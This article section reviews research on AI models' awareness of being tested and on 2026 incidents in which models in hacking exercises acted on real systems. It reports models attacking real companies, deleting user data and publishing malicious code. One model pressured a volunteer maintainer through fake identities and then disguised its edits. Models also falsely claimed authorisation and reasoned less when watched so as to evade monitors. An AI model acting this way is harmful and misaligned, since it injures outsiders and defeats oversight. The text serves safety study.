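Using a human tester instead of a simulated user removes the clues in its writing, and a human can react to what the model does. None of these studies replaced the auditor with a person in the same scenario, so they don't show how much of the models' awareness of being tested comes from the simulated user. Human testers may have a limited effect, since models also recognise tests from the task and from invented files, which would stay the same.

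Human testers are also too slow to measure rare behaviour. Astra received one serious flag per 1,600 simulated tasks, so a tester might work for months without seeing a case. A more practical use of human testers would be to repeat a few hundred automated audits, with everything else unchanged, and see whether the model behaves differently. Researchers have already made this comparison in customer service by replacing the simulated customer with people.

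Developers can also keep checking after release, when the users are real. In the last step of their method, Williams and colleagues run the same graders on real conversations to check the forecast. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy analysis, recommends stronger safeguards after release, along with readable reasoning and meaningful access for outside testers. OpenAI monitors for misaligned behaviour in all of Astra's external use that involves tools. Such monitoring finds problems only after they occur, and it can itself affect a model. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, Astra sometimes wrote much less of its reasoning when told that a monitor would read it, which occasionally let it escape detection by monitors that saw only the reasoning.

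## The 2026 incidents in which models acted on real systems during tests

In 2026, several models mistook real computer systems for parts of a test, and one treated a real person as part of one. All of the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden information. Developers use these exercises to measure hacking skill, so they switch off the filters that would normally block such activity.

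### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), also from Anthropic, added a fourth case on 9 September.

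In each case, Claude's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were off limits.

| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and took and deleted user data | Real, but part of the exercise |
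| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised the company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise |

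Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, while the other cases involved one run each. The early Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to give up, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

### The UK institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access to see what they could do with the resources of a real attacker.

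In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, a volunteer who was not part of the exercise, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four cases, but in AISI's incident, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code.

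A faulty prompt in some of AISI's runs made the exercise seem unsolvable within the rules. But the model also took unsanctioned actions in runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain its behavior.

### How the models interpreted the evidence

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, and called the models' belief that they were in a simulation "arguably" reasonable. By September, it had concluded that the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

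To test for bias, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received during its run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, whereas the original had clearly made that judgment for only 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for the research model, at 66% compared with 31%, in the period when it was debating whether the internet was real.

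Some gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that everything was simulated, and because exercises often include realistic details. But under the odds rule for inferring a partner's type, enough evidence should outweigh even a strong expectation. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of a simulation, and each independent clue is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, seven clues make the real internet the better guess.

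Mythos 5's answers moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 decided to publish the package, it acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of answers. That share then fell to about 15%, and for a long stretch to almost zero. Mythos 5 also took the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were staged.

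### Changing what the models knew

Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with altered transcripts, to see which facts would make the models stop:

| Model | What Anthropic added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the internet was real | No clear change in behaviour |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the service was on the public internet | Never published the package by the original route |
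| Research model | A statement in its reasoning that the situation was real | Backed off every time, compared with 14% after a neutral statement |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | Accessed the company's site in 67% of replays, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | Accessed the site in 23% of replays, mostly just to read it |
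| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | Never accessed the site |

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the technical signs raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Even after the plain statement, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of replays.

Opus 4.7 already believed that the company was real, so more evidence made no difference. Its behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. It said it was authorised in 75% of answers, but always withdrew the claim when Anthropic asked who had authorised it.

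Mythos 5 also tended to continue with what it was already doing. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped it in 90% of replays when given immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when given three turns earlier.

### Re-creating the attack on the maintainer

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, re-created AISI's most serious case in a simulation. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text, an agent on a long task regularly replaces its history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They replaced words such as "personas", which wrongly described real people as simulated, and then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the attack would affect real people and that the maintainer was not an authorised target.

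The researchers let Mythos 5 continue from the edited summary while another model invented the results of its actions. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer. With about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when continuing from the summary, it continued the attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

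Mythos 5 continued even when its notes said that real people would be affected. But those notes also listed the attack among the next steps, so they gave conflicting guidance. The model also started partway through an attack, which may have made it more likely to continue.

Five other models also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. Only Opus 5.5 never attacked, possibly because it more often suspected that the researchers were testing its alignment. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and actions was clear in just three models (Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5).

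Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file in the maintainer's project that contained instructions for an AI coding assistant. It often concluded that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all supporting the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used more of them than any other model tested.

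### Belief and behaviour in new exercises

To find out how common such attacks were, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 new simulated exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also searched the models' reasoning for statements that the results of their actions were fabricated, and for their reasons for holding back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Called results fabricated | Main reason for holding back |
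|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Harmful or out of scope |
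| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5's result of zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's, because GPT-5.5 mainly held back when an attack looked impractical. The newer Anthropic models recognised alignment tests more often than Mythos 5, which mentioned that it might be in a test in only 2% of runs. Some of their improvement may therefore come from recognising that they were being tested.

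In more than half of their runs, most models considered whether internet services such as GitHub were simulated. All except Astra called these services real more often than simulated, and many called them both real and simulated in the same run. Across models, there was no simple link between believing the services were real and how the models behaved. Astra almost always called its results fabricated, but Mythos 5 seldom did and attacked almost twice as often as Astra.

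Anthropic found a clearer link in its simulated exercises. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are higher than in AISI's exercises partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of action and its automated auditor tried to provoke them. In every harmful run, the model described at least part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors.

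These beliefs were correct, since the exercises were simulated. The link also doesn't show whether a model attacks because it believes nobody is real or adopts that belief because it is already inclined to continue.

### Three explanations

Anthropic originally said the models had drawn a reasonable conclusion from a false prompt. That probably explains some of their early mistakes. It fits AISI's incident less well, because internet access there was intentional, and it cannot explain why Opus 4.7 attacked a company it had identified as real.

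The models may also have learned to assume they are in a simulation because so much of their training takes place in one. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions on the grounds that its surroundings were simulated. In one episode, it paid with a colleague's credit card because it was in "a sandbox anyway". It was in a sandbox, but the same habit would be harmful on real systems, much as the handover robot's timing failed with a slower partner. But the habit became less common as training went on, and Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

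Alternatively, the models may have been reckless regardless of what they believed. Mythos 5's behaviour in the replays supports this, since evidence that changed its statements often didn't change its actions. But recklessness alone doesn't explain the behaviour of the research model, which backed off whenever it stated in its reasoning that the situation was real.

Järviniemi and colleagues suggest a combination, which they call "motivated reasoning". Training may favour models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish a task, whether or not the evidence supports it. They describe their evidence for this cause as indirect. Anthropic has some related evidence from a version of Mythos 5 that had more training on alignment tasks, including impossible ones where the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, it averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, compared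 with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the released model's training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them. It now considers this a mistake.

Biased reasoning can also mislead the systems that monitor a model. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the package incident. It flagged about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the messages, actions and results.

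### Real surroundings and real people

Whether a model's surroundings are real is a separate question from whether its partner is human, because a real server may run with no one watching it and a person can take part in a simulated exercise. Both questions arose when Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for an AI agent, and in the simulated runs where it accepted that the systems were real but not that the people were.

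In the replays, the models differed in whether their restraint depended on believing that real people were affected. The research model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it considered its target real, while Opus 4.7's depended on whether it had permission. Mythos 5 often continued after acknowledging that it could harm someone, but usually stopped when explicitly forbidden.

Unlike the points experiment with GPT-4o-mini, none of these experiments changed only whether the target was human. Researchers could do this by keeping the systems, task and model's permissions the same, and describing the maintainer as a person in some runs and an automated account in others. For safety, they would have to run the test in a simulation, so they would also need to check whether the model believed the description.
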